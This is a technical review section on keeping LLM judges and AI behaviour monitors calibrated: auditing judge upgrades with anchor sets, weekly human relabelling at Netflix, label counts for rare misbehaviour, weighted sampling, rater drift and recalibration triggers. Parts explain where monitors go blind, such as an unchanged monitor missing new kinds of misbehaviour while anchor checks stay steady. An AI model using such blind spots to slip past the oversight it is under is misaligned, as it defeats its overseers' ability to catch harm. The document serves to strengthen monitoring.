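Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on a fixed set of 348 machine-learning research proposals. They had downloaded the models, so no vendor could change them during the study. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and used most of the others to check whether the anchors gave accurate results.

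Qwen 3.6 scored both the anchors and the other proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Zhang and Yang classify this as mainly a shift in the scale's origin. The higher scores also contradict the common belief that newer judges are always harsher.

Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the average score on the wider set of proposals shifted by only 0.11 standard deviations, which could be chance. But the new version scored weak proposals 0.80 lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. These effects largely cancelled, so a developer watching the average would have missed a major change in how the judge ranked the proposals. The change seems to have been an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores matched the human reviewers' ratings better than those of any of the other five judges. In such a case, the developer should use the new judge but shouldn't compare its scores with the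 old ones.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so almost any threshold would flag nearly all of them or nearly none. The judge still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. The failure was in converting its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores. On a set of 48 code samples, the same model worked normally, with 31% of its scores on the most common value, so testing it only on code would not have revealed the problem.

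Some of the reordering was random. Zhang and Yang measured how much of the top 30% of proposals changed when a new version replaced the old one, and found 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. But Qwen's top 30% also changed by 24% to 29% when they ran the same version twice. In a separate comparison that allowed for this randomness, the upgrade accounted for 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Without a repeat run of the same version, a developer could mistake random variation for a change in the judge.

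### Upgrades and accuracy

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested upgrades differently, by checking whether the new judge's verdicts were more often correct. They compared each judge with the next across four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2, using four datasets. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from the smallest to the next size reliably improved accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it.

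Two versions of a judge can have the same accuracy on an anchor set but give different verdicts. If a new version corrects 50 old mistakes and makes 50 new ones, its accuracy stays the same but 100 verdicts have changed. A developer comparing versions should therefore count changed verdicts as well as correct ones. Both versions also have to be tested under the same conditions, including the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues found that reversing only the order of the two answers changed 14.7% of the latest MiniMax release's verdicts on one dataset, so a different order could be mistaken for a change in the judge.

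### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang turn their findings into a check that a developer can run before switching judges. Both versions score the 48 anchors a few times, which takes about 200 calls in all, and the developer then looks for each failure in turn:

1. If more than half of the new judge's scores are the same, or if it barely separates sound anchors from flawed ones (by less than 0.30 standard deviations), it has lost resolution.
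2. If the two versions rank the anchors less consistently than each version does when run twice, the order has changed.
3. If the versions disagree about more than 10% of the anchors at the pass mark, the developer should recalibrate.

The developer should look for lost resolution first because the other two results mean little if nearly all the scores are the same. The share of identical scores is a more reliable sign of lost resolution than the separation rule, which on its own caught Mistral's collapse only about half the time when Zhang and Yang redrew the anchors at random. For judges that hadn't collapsed, about 24 anchors usually gave the same diagnosis as the full 48, as long as the developer deliberately included both sound and flawed ones.

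The researchers set these limits after seeing most of the data, then tested them on two more pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more generous than the smaller one. In both cases, the researchers concluded that the judge worked but needed recalibration. They checked this result for the GPT pair on 220 other proposals, where recalibration reduced disagreement at the pass mark from 33% to 19%.

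That remaining 19% suggests that the diagnosis was incomplete. In the tests on the two new pairs, the researchers applied only their limits for separation and for disagreement at the pass mark. In their figures, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed less with each other on the order of the anchors than either did with itself. The second step treats this as a changed order, which calls for rescoring. The same is true of every pair where they measured both versions' consistency, including Qwen, so the step seems to flag nearly every upgrade. A developer would probably have to decide how much reordering matters for the job. For a monitor that feeds a review queue, that means counting how many known bad items drop below the threshold.

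### What anchors can't show

Anchors can also overstate or understate a change in live traffic. For Gemma, the shift on the anchors was nearly three times the shift on the other proposals. For the GPT pair, the anchors showed a shift of 0.45 standard deviations and 12.5% disagreement at the pass mark, compared with 0.73 and 33% on the wider set. Li's test pools all the topics, so it also reacts slowly if the judge changes on only one of them. If code makes up a tenth of the anchors and the judge starts scoring only code 0.25 lower, the average score falls by just 0.025.

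More or better-chosen anchors would reduce these errors, but no fixed anchor set can reveal that an unchanged judge is failing on new traffic. In an earlier example, a monitor missed a growing share of misbehaviour as a new kind spread. If the monitor had rescored its anchors every hour during that period, the results would have stayed the same, because neither the monitor nor the anchors had changed and the new misbehaviour was only in the traffic.

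The table shows the verdict that Li's rule would give in four situations, assuming that each alarm works as intended.

| What happened | Scores on traffic | Scores on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product got worse and the judge noticed | Fall | Unchanged | Product |
| The judge became stricter | Fall | Fall | Judge |
| An unchanged judge marks down harmless new traffic | Fall | Unchanged | Product |
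| An unchanged judge misses new misbehaviour | Unchanged | Unchanged | No change |

The first and third situations look identical, so a verdict against the product means only that something changed outside the judge. The product may be worse, or its users may have started writing in a language or style that the judge misreads. Li's experiments couldn't include this second possibility because they simulated a worse product by selecting responses that the stronger judge had scored low, which made the judge right by definition.

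The fourth situation is more dangerous for a behaviour monitor because it triggers no alarm. A developer could take steady results on the anchors as evidence that the monitor still works, when they show only that it still works on the anchors. People have to label recent traffic to find the missed cases.

Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically, mainly because the human standard can change. If a developer rewrites the policy, the old labels no longer show the correct verdicts, and people have to label the anchors again. A refresh can also bring in recent traffic, but the developer should compare the judge's verdicts with the new labels before setting a new baseline. Otherwise the baseline will include the judge's mistakes on the new items, and the test will not flag them.

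## Weekly human re-labelling in a deployed system, and how many labels are enough

Fixed anchors can't show how a monitor copes with new traffic, so people have to keep labelling recent items. Few companies have published how they organise this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine at the streaming company Netflix. The LLM judges there check short AI-written messages that explain why Netflix recommends a title, for example by comparing it with something the viewer has already watched. Although these judges don't look for misbehaviour, they present the usual labelling problem, because the system writes hundreds of thousands of explanations a week and people can read only a few hundred.

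### The weekly routine

Three judges each check one rule that every explanation must satisfy. If an explanation fails, the system sends it back to the generating model with the judge's reason, up to three times, and drops it if it still fails.

Each week, Netflix samples about 300 explanations, with extra weight on new titles. The sample has fixed proportions of explanations that passed at once, that passed after revision and that the system dropped. At least three raters label each explanation, and the majority verdict becomes the human label. Netflix also adds the new labels to its judge-tuning set, which began with about 900 items.

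The test for drift compares the judge with the raters. Kong and colleagues score the judge against the majority labels, then score each rater against the same labels. They do this for the share of bad explanations rejected (sensitivity, although they call it specificity), the share of good ones passed, and how often a bad one is rejected for the right reason. On each measure, the judge has to satisfy

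judge's score ≥ mean of the raters' scores − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Netflix applies the test to the whole sample and separately to new titles. If the judge scores below the threshold, an automatic process rewrites its instructions using the enlarged set of labels. A person reviews the new version before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

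### Five weeks without an alert

During a five-week online test with tens of millions of users, the judges passed every measure in every weekly sample, including on new titles. Netflix therefore never had to re-tune them and has tried the automatic repair only offline.

Either the judges were stable or the band was wide enough to hide a decline. Kong and colleagues don't publish the weekly scores or the width of the band, but an example shows how wide it can be. Suppose 60 of the 300 explanations are bad according to the majority, and three raters catch 57, 54 and 48 of them. The mean is 53 and the standard deviation is 4.6, so the judge passes if it catches at least 44, or 73%. If its true sensitivity had dropped from 0.90 to 0.80, it would fail in only about 8% of weeks. The chance of at least one failure in five weeks would be about one in three.

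The band can also be too narrow. If the raters catch 59, 58 and 57, the judge must catch at least 56, and an unchanged judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 would fail by chance nearly one week in five. A standard deviation calculated from three people can easily be a sixth of its true value or twice that value, so the threshold may move a lot from week to week through chance alone.

The lack of alerts suggests that the band was usually wide and that the test would probably miss small declines. Three judges, three measures, two groups of titles and five weeks allow up to 90 comparisons. If 5% of those had produced false alarms, Netflix would have seen four or five.

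The comparison disadvantages the judge because each rater's vote helps decide the majority and the judge's doesn't. If three raters and a judge are each right about 90% of items, and their errors are independent, each rater will match the majority on 91% of items, but the judge will match it on only about 88%. An equally accurate judge therefore scores about three points lower than a rater, which makes the judge's pass slightly more impressive.

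Kong and colleagues deliberately let the band widen when people find a sample hard, so that the difficulty doesn't count against the judge. This is reasonable, but the band also widens when the guidelines are unclear about new content, which is where drift is most likely. The five quiet weeks make a collapse unlikely but are weak evidence against a decline of five or ten points. Pooling the samples would help, because with 60 bad items a week, five weeks would give 300, enough to estimate average sensitivity to within about 3.5 points.

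The weekly reading also turned up problems that no agreement score would show. For instance, some explanations compared stand-up specials based on shared tags, although the shows came from very different cultural contexts. Others satisfied every rule but were still confusing.

### How many labels rare misbehaviour requires

A sample of 300 is much less informative when bad items are rare. The 95% margin of error for a sensitivity p, estimated from n bad items, is roughly

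1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, n is 138. All 138 items must actually be harmful, because harmless items carry no information about sensitivity. At a base rate of 2%, a developer has to label about 6,900 random items to find them. At 300 labels a week, that takes 23 weeks, by which time the monitored model or its users may have changed. At a base rate of 0.5%, the developer has to label about 27,700 items.

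Detecting a change requires even more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80, a developer needs about 200 bad items from before the change and another 200 from after it. At a 2% base rate, that means labelling about 10,000 randomly sampled items from each period.

Reviewers can find bad items quickly among the monitor's flags, but finding the ones it missed is slow. In the running example, at a base rate of 2%, the monitor flags 3,760 of every 100,000 items and misses 200 bad ones, which are among the 96,240 unflagged items. Reviewers who label 1,000 of the unflagged items find about two misses on average, and one time in eight they find none.

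Labelling mistakes also matter more when bad items are rare. Suppose a single reader recognises every bad item but wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones as bad. At a 2% base rate, about a third of the items marked bad are then harmless. The monitor rightly leaves nearly all of these unflagged, so they look like misses, and a true sensitivity of 0.90 appears to be 0.61. Taking the majority of three readers with independent errors raises the figure to 0.89. Sending two more readers only the items that the first reader marks as bad, about 3% of the total, would take far less work. However, it wouldn't recover bad items the first reader overlooked, and readers who share a misunderstanding would still outvote the correct label.

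### Sampling by verdict or by score

A stratified sample divides the traffic into groups, or strata, and takes a chosen number of items from each. Suppose a developer labels 500 flagged items and 1,000 unflagged ones from the example. About 239 of the flagged items and two of the unflagged ones are bad. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 239 / 241, or 99%, which is far too high because flagged items make up a much larger share of the sample than of the traffic.

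Each label should instead count for the number of items it represents. A label on a flagged item represents 3,760 / 500 = 7.5 items, and a label on an unflagged item represents 96,240 / 1,000 = 96. The weighted counts are about 1,800 bad items caught and 192 missed, which gives the correct sensitivity of 90%.

Leaving out the weights can also hide drift. If true sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.80, the unweighted estimate from the same sampling plan would fall only from 99.1% to 98.2%. The formulas Kong and colleagues give for their measures are unweighted ratios of counts, so their judges' sensitivity could have fallen by more than the weekly scores indicated. The distortion is smaller when bad items are common among those that pass.

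Dividing items only into flagged and unflagged doesn't make the sensitivity estimate more precise. With the 1,500 labels above, the estimate's standard error is about 6 points, compared with 5.5 for 1,500 random items. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the misses, and this split doesn't help find them.

The monitor's score can help reviewers choose which unflagged items to label if missed items tend to score just below the threshold. The table divides the unflagged items into the 4,000 with the highest scores and the remaining 92,240. It assumes 500 labels from each group, except in the first row, where all 1,000 are drawn at random from all unflagged items.

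| Misses among the 4,000 highest-scoring unflagged items | Misses found with 1,000 labels | Standard error of the sensitivity | Value of one label in random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used, random sample | 2 | 6.2 points | 1 |
| 150 of 200 | 19 | 4.6 points | 1.9 |
| 190 of 200 | 24 | 2.6 points | 5.8 |

In the second row, the developer finds nine times as many misses but reduces the standard error by only a quarter. The 50 misses among the low scorers cause most of the remaining error, because each one found adds 184 to the estimated total. Developers most need the method for new kinds of misbehaviour, but these may get low scores, where the method works least well.

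*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sampling by score to estimate how many violating comments a platform has missed. It points out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people supply the labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) gives a favourable example, with a classifier that detects paragraphs about wages and scores most of them above 0.9. Taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and weighting them reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

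Some developers decide against weighting because the weights would be very large. *Agile Modeling* (2023) reports a decision against weighting for image classifiers, partly because the lowest score band contains so many images that each label there would have an extreme weight. Unweighted samples are useful for finding hard cases, but their error rates don't represent those on live traffic.

Score-weighted sampling, also called importance sampling, gives each item its own chance of selection instead of grouping items into bands. If an item is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be under random sampling, its label counts one tenth as much. Every item that could be an error must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will miss any errors the sampling plan excludes.

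*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified and score-weighted sampling. The method divides the traffic into strata, samples by score within each one, corrects each label for its chance of selection and averages the results in proportion to the strata's sizes. The paper tests it on six datasets, including a private one in which the classifier mislabelled about 0.44% of 342,035 items. With 500 labels, each label was worth 2.6 randomly sampled ones under stratified sampling, 4.2 under score-weighted sampling and 6.3 under the combination.

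Combining strata with score-weighting isn't always better than score-weighting alone. With 2,500 labels on the same data, a label was worth 4.5 under the combination and 4.9 under score-weighting alone. On a dataset of breast tumours, the chosen scores predicted errors poorly, and score-weighting alone did no better than random sampling. Adding strata raised the value of a label to 1.65.

These figures apply to the overall error rate, so a developer shouldn't expect the same gains for sensitivity. In the running example, 1,960 of the monitor's 2,160 errors are false flags and only 200 are misses. A sample can therefore give a good estimate of the total while containing few of the misses.

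### By the calendar or after an event

A given number of labels is more likely to reveal drift if a developer collects them when and where something has changed. In an earlier example, a monitor's sensitivity in one language fell from 90% to 30%. Among 300 unflagged conversations in that language, people would find an average of 0.6 misses before the fall and 4.3 after it. The chance of finding three or more would rise from 2.5% to about 80%. An ordinary weekly sample of 300 unflagged conversations from the whole product would include only about 30 in that language, with an average of fewer than 0.5 misses among them even after the fall.

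This is the reason to label after events such as a new release, a new tool or a launch in another country. Netflix's weekly schedule partly does this by giving extra weight to new titles. However, a developer can only respond to changes that somebody has recorded.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines an AI agent that interviews job applicants for micro1, a recruitment company. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight. The scores measure the agent's quality, not a monitor's agreement with people, but they can be compared with a dated log of changes to the system.

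The log contained three releases that affected the agent's behaviour. Average scores rose by 0.20 standard deviations around the April release, hardly changed around the mid-July release, and rose by 0.12 around the late-July release. The largest jump, of 0.34, came in late May, seven weeks after the previous release, and nothing in the log explains it. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the vendor may have updated the model under the same name, or different people may have been applying for jobs. A company that collected labels only after releases wouldn't have noticed the jump until July.

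Zhang and Esposito also estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. They treat quality as a quantity that wanders at random between evaluations. After h weeks without new labels,

variance of the current estimate = variance at the last batch + q × h

where q is the variance that unrecorded changes add each week. The standard error in their data grows to 0.18 after four weeks and 0.25 after eight. After about five weeks it reaches 0.20, the size of the largest change around a release, so the company could no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened. The 95% interval runs from one week to 21, because 14 batches say little about q and most of the unrecorded movement came from the single jump in May.

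Their model also gives a rule for how often to collect labels. If sampling error is small, the interval with the lowest total cost is

h = √(2c / (κ × q))

where c is the cost of a batch and κ is how much the company loses per unit of variance in its estimate. Quality that wanders four times as fast justifies labelling twice as often. They don't compute an interval for micro1 because they don't know c or κ, and few developers could put a figure on κ for undetected misbehaviour.

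Labelling after every event would waste some effort, since neither the mid-July release nor the vendor's April launch of a new model, which micro1 hadn't adopted, had a visible effect. The evidence still favours labelling both after events and at fixed intervals. A larger batch aimed at whatever has changed can measure the effect of a known event, while a small, regular random sample gives some chance of noticing changes that nobody recorded.

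### Criteria that change during labelling

More labels don't help if the people who supply them have started to apply a different standard. This can happen without anyone rewriting the policy, because grading a model's outputs shapes the criteria people use to grade them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift.

In one study, nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for a language model that extracted well-known names from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their marks.

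Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the extracted items be proper nouns. Another participant wasn't sure whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, although the output seemed fine.

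Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. Any change to a monitored model or its prompt can therefore lead the same raters to apply a new standard to the new outputs. The study was small, and its participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool and were still designing their own criteria. Trained raters with a settled policy should drift less, but they will also encounter cases that the policy's writers didn't foresee.

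Later studies followed people for longer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated chatbot answers during 182 conversations over two weeks and later re-rated some of them. They sometimes changed a rating after running the chatbot's code or trying its recipe. Ratings of trust showed the clearest shift in one direction. A rating changed after trying the answer is better informed, so a change of mind isn't always an error. People who label data for behaviour monitors have a similar problem when an agent's action looks harmless until someone discovers its effect.

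*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label the same texts for techniques of social influence before and after a long labelling task. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was low, with a mean Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts). The paper notes that some labels must change if people are to improve at the task.

### Raters who tire, differ or leave

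Raters can also become less careful. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how many times in a row each of three annotators gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Runs of five or more became common in the batches where kappa fell most steeply. Fatigue would explain the longer runs, but so would less varied texts in those batches.

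A change of raters can affect the results more than drift does. In the third round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen an apparent sudden rise in stigma.

At micro1, a new reviewer had the opposite effect and concealed an improvement. The reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer. Raw scores stayed flat from March to August, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that quality had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

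No single correction would have fixed this, because the two reviewers nearly agreed on whether the video froze but differed by 1.40 standard deviations on whether the agent responded quickly enough. The new reviewer was also stricter overall but reported critical failures in fewer interviews (2.0% against 5.0%). Zhang and Esposito therefore recommend estimating the difference separately for each part of the rubric. That requires two raters to score some of the same batches, with at least one rater continuing from each batch to the next. Here the first reviewer scored every batch, and her scores alone also showed an improvement.

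Overlapping raters can't reveal a change they share. If both reviewers gradually became more lenient, the adjusted scores would rise just as if the agent had improved. Majority labels at Netflix have the same weakness, because a shift in all the raters' standards would shift the majority too.

### Labelling old items again

To detect a shared change, a developer can mix old items into the current batch, without telling the raters which they are, and compare the new labels with the old ones. Running the current monitor on the same items shows whether the monitor has changed as well. Suppose agreement on recent traffic has fallen:

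| Raters' labels on old items | Monitor's verdicts on old items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The monitor misreads something in the new traffic |
| Changed | Unchanged | The human standard has changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | The monitor has changed |
| Changed | Changed | Both have changed |

People label inconsistently even when their standard stays the same, so "unchanged" can't mean identical labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label to 61 items and the other to 67. The first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which suggests noise rather than drift.

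A developer should therefore look at the direction of the changes. If raters relabel 200 old items and change 14 labels, seven in each direction, there is no sign of a new standard. If 12 of the 14 change from harmless to bad, the raters have probably become stricter, since an imbalance that large would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The old items should include many borderline cases, where a change of standard shows first. Some original raters should also take part. If they repeat their old labels while newer raters don't, the shift comes from the change in team rather than a change in the original raters' standard.

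*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar control to correct its results. The same scientists rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, with one idea included in both. The change in that idea's rating showed how far their standards had moved. If its rating fell by half a point and new ideas scored the same as earlier ones, the new ideas would really be half a point better. A single idea is a fragile basis for this correction, because raters may grow tired of it or remember it. A larger set of old items would be safer.

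Re-labelling old items is especially useful after a deliberate change to the guidelines. When Netflix's weekly reading reveals a recurring problem, its experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judges' instructions follow. Agreement between raters and judges can therefore stay high even though the meaning of a "bad" explanation has changed. If raters reject 24% of a set of old explanations under the old guidelines and 30% under the new ones, a similar rise in the weekly failure rate may come entirely from the revision.

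## When to recalibrate: timed and error-based triggers compared

When new labels show more disagreement than before, the developer has to decide whether to repair the monitor. Repairing it after every bad batch means reacting to noise, while waiting too long lets misbehaviour through. A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, for when to make the repair. It can be based on a schedule or on the monitor's measured error. Kleinkop and colleagues compared the two on a judge whose model stayed fixed while its prompt was revised using accumulated human feedback.

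### The experiment

The data came from FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English online-shop conversations that people rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. Scores run from 1 (problematic) to 5 (unproblematic). In each run, a judge scored 500 conversation turns in order. The error measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the mean of three human ratings. If the human ratings average 4.3 and the judge gives 3, the error on that turn is 1.3.

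One judge used GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the other used a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4. The team tried several ways of revising the prompt. In Rubric Synthesis, the larger GPT-5.4 reads some of the feedback, writes twelve candidate rubrics and keeps the best one, or the current rubric if none beats it. GEPA rewrites the prompt through repeated mutation and selection, SIMBA adds rules and examples, and TPE only chooses which examples to include.

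The timed trigger starts the first revision at turn 20 and makes each gap 1.5 times as long as the last, so revisions start at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The error-based trigger starts a revision whenever the mean error over a window of the latest 20 or 50 turns reaches a threshold. It then empties the window, so the next revision can't start until it has 20 or 50 new labels.

After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the stream. This resembles the earlier change in base rate more than the arrival of a new kind of misbehaviour.

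### Error before and after the shift

The table shows median errors under the timed trigger on one type of stream, Low–First. The approximate figures in the top row are inferred from the reported percentage improvements.

| Judge and revision method | Before the shift (turns 164–214) | Just after it (215–265) | After the next revision (266–417) | After the last revision (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
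| GPT, prompt never revised | about 0.83 | about 0.62 | about 0.69 | about 0.70 |
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT, GEPA | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT, GEPA then TPE | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Revising the prompt helped a great deal before the shift, but most of that advantage disappeared afterwards. By the end, every method tested did better than the unrevised prompt again, though most by a smaller margin than before the shift.

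In the top row, the unrevised GPT judge agreed with people better after the shift than before it. The damage here came from the revisions. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the revisions had fitted the prompt to the earlier conversations, but say they haven't established this.

On another type of stream, the next revision increased the error. For the GPT judge with the medium Rubric Synthesis, the error rose from 0.36 before the shift to 1.10 just after it, then to 1.33 after the revision at turn 265. It fell to 0.44 only after turn 417. The choice of test cases may explain the delay. By default, each revision uses the feedback since the last one and is tested on the batch before that feedback. At turn 265, the test batch was turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift, so the procedure favoured prompts that suited the old conversations.

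### Where the two triggers differed

The researchers tried the error-based trigger only with the GPT judge, on Low–First streams and with two revision methods. These are the median errors over the whole stream:

| Trigger | GEPA | Rubric Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Timed | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Error of 0.4 over 20 turns | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Error of 0.6 over 20 turns | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Error of 0.4 over 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.52 |
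| Error of 0.6 over 50 turns | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The most sensitive trigger did best, but for Rubric Synthesis the least sensitive one did worse than timed recalibration. The lead over timed recalibration is uncertain for GEPA, because another table in the paper gives GEPA's timed result as 0.55, which would nearly erase the advantage of the 50-turn windows.

The best setting also revised the prompt most often. Its threshold of 0.4 was below the judge's typical error, so the trigger would have fired in many windows even without a shift. It could have started up to 25 revisions in 500 turns, compared with six on the timetable. A timetable with one revision every 20 turns might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

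Revisions also use tokens. In the runs without a shift, the medium SIMBA setting used about 18.7 million tokens to bring Gemma's error to 0.50, and the large setting used 26.3 million without lowering it further. The Rubric Synthesis settings used far fewer tokens but, as the table shows, could fail badly after a shift.

Each turn's human rating was available immediately, which is rare for a deployed monitor. If people labelled 5% of conversations, a window of 20 labels would span 400 turns instead of 20, and any delay in labelling would add to that. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as well as their use of a single dataset and only three repetitions per condition.

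### When the number of repairs is limited

Timed retraining did better in a larger study of ordinary classifiers, *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), which ran 3,933 simulations with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. For classifiers that stayed fixed between retrainings, evenly timed retraining reached 70.3% accuracy after an abrupt change in simulated data, compared with 61.8% for an error threshold and 61.4% for a statistical drift test. After a gradual change, the figures were 71.2%, 61.4% and 55.2%. The error threshold did better only when the data kept switching between two states, and that difference could be due to chance.

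The error threshold did badly because it used up its retrainings too early. When retraining was quick, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. The threshold was 27% error over 200 items, only about one standard error (about 3 points) above the normal 23.8%, so chance variation alone could trigger retraining. Slower retraining raised accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% after an abrupt change, because no new retraining could start while one was in progress.

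Kleinkop and colleagues set no limit on revisions, so a false trigger used extra tokens but didn't prevent a later repair. Most teams that rely on human reviewers are closer to Dasari's situation. A natural compromise is to make repairs on a fixed schedule and add an early one when errors rise sharply. Dasari proposes this for future work but did not test it. Labels arrived immediately in this study too.

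A trigger can prompt an alert instead of a repair. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that retrains only if a drift test has fired, enough labels are available and accuracy has measurably fallen. Otherwise, it alerts a person and keeps the current model. On streams with a known date of change, this system retrained before the change only an eighth to a third as often as one that retrained on every drift alarm. But its overall score, the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each action, was worse on most of these streams.

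The result depends on the penalty for retraining. When one retraining was penalised no more than a single wrong prediction, dropping the staged test of new models improved the score on 11 of 13 streams. With higher retraining penalties, the cautious approach beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. Repairing a behaviour monitor is usually far more burdensome than one wrong verdict, which favours caution, although missing a serious case can be much worse than either.

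### Setting an error-based trigger

Suppose people label 30 items a week, and the developer investigates if the monitor is wrong on six or more. A monitor with a true error rate of 10% will make three errors a week on average, but by chance it will make six or more in about 7% of weeks. If its error rate has risen to 25%, the developer will investigate in about 80% of weeks.

The developer could instead wait two weeks and judge 60 labels together:

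| Rule | False alarms per window (10% error) | False alarms per year | Fires at 15% error | Fires at 25% error | Average wait at 25% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 errors in 30 | 7.3% | 3.8 | 29% | 80% | 1.3 weeks |
| 10 errors in 60 | 7.3% | 1.9 | 41% | 95% | 2.1 weeks |
| 12 errors in 60 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 18% | 85% | 2.3 weeks |

The waits assume that the change happens at the start of a window and that labels arrive without delay. If the risk of a false alarm per window stays the same, doubling the window halves false alarms per year and makes each check more likely to catch a real decline. But a large decline goes unnoticed for almost a week longer. If the developer keeps the same 20% limit (12 of 60), false alarms become very rare, but the rule misses most declines to 15%.

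These figures apply to windows that don't overlap. Checking a sliding window after every label would raise more false alarms, as it would for the label-free alarms discussed earlier.

If all 30 items are truly bad, the same figures mean that sensitivity fell from 90% to 75%. But when misbehaviour is rare, 30 randomly chosen items may not include enough bad ones for the rule to work. A weekly trigger for misses would therefore usually need targeted sampling or a longer window.

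### Choosing what to repair

A developer can move the monitor's threshold, convert its scores to a new scale, rewrite its prompt or retrain it. Moving the threshold is the smallest change, and it can be enough when the monitor still ranks inputs well, as many probes did after model updates. Shire and Kim describe a study that reset a threshold by matching its old decisions on harmless inputs. This restored the false-alarm rate only when the inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold.

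Score mapping converts each score into a better estimate of the human label. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested a version that matches percentiles. If 30% of a judge's scores are at or below 2, and 30% of human scores are at or below 3, a judge's 2 becomes a 3. Across five datasets, the method reduced the median error by 31%. Stopping after 200 labels typically left the error within 5% to 6% of the best result in the same run, and stopping after 100 left it within about 9%. The median correlation between the judges' and people's rankings stayed at 0.494, because mapping rescales the scores but barely changes their order.

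A map can also go out of date. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) moved maps between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics and summarization. Platt scaling, a two-parameter map, made the judge's probabilities worse than no map in 34% of cases when fitted on the old task. A simpler one-parameter map is safer when labels are few. Fitted on only 16 labels from the new task, it made the probabilities worse in 9% of cases. Most of the improvement came from the simpler map rather than the fresh labels, since that map did harm in only 13% of cases when fitted on the old task.

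A calibration map can improve probabilities and still lead to worse decisions. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on other tasks and kept a cut-off of 0.5, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728. A developer who changes the map therefore has to set the cut-off again.

As with the essay judges, correcting the average bias does little to make individual scores more accurate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges with workers' ratings and reduced the average bias almost to zero, but the mapped scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Using the same constant for every item, without the judge's scores, removed the average bias about as well.

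If the judge misreads the new cases, the developer can revise the judge's prompt, but this may not help. *RankJudge* (2026) tried adding guidance, deliberation, structure and thinking time, and none of the four improved the judge. It recommends switching judges instead, which requires the checks on judge upgrades described earlier.

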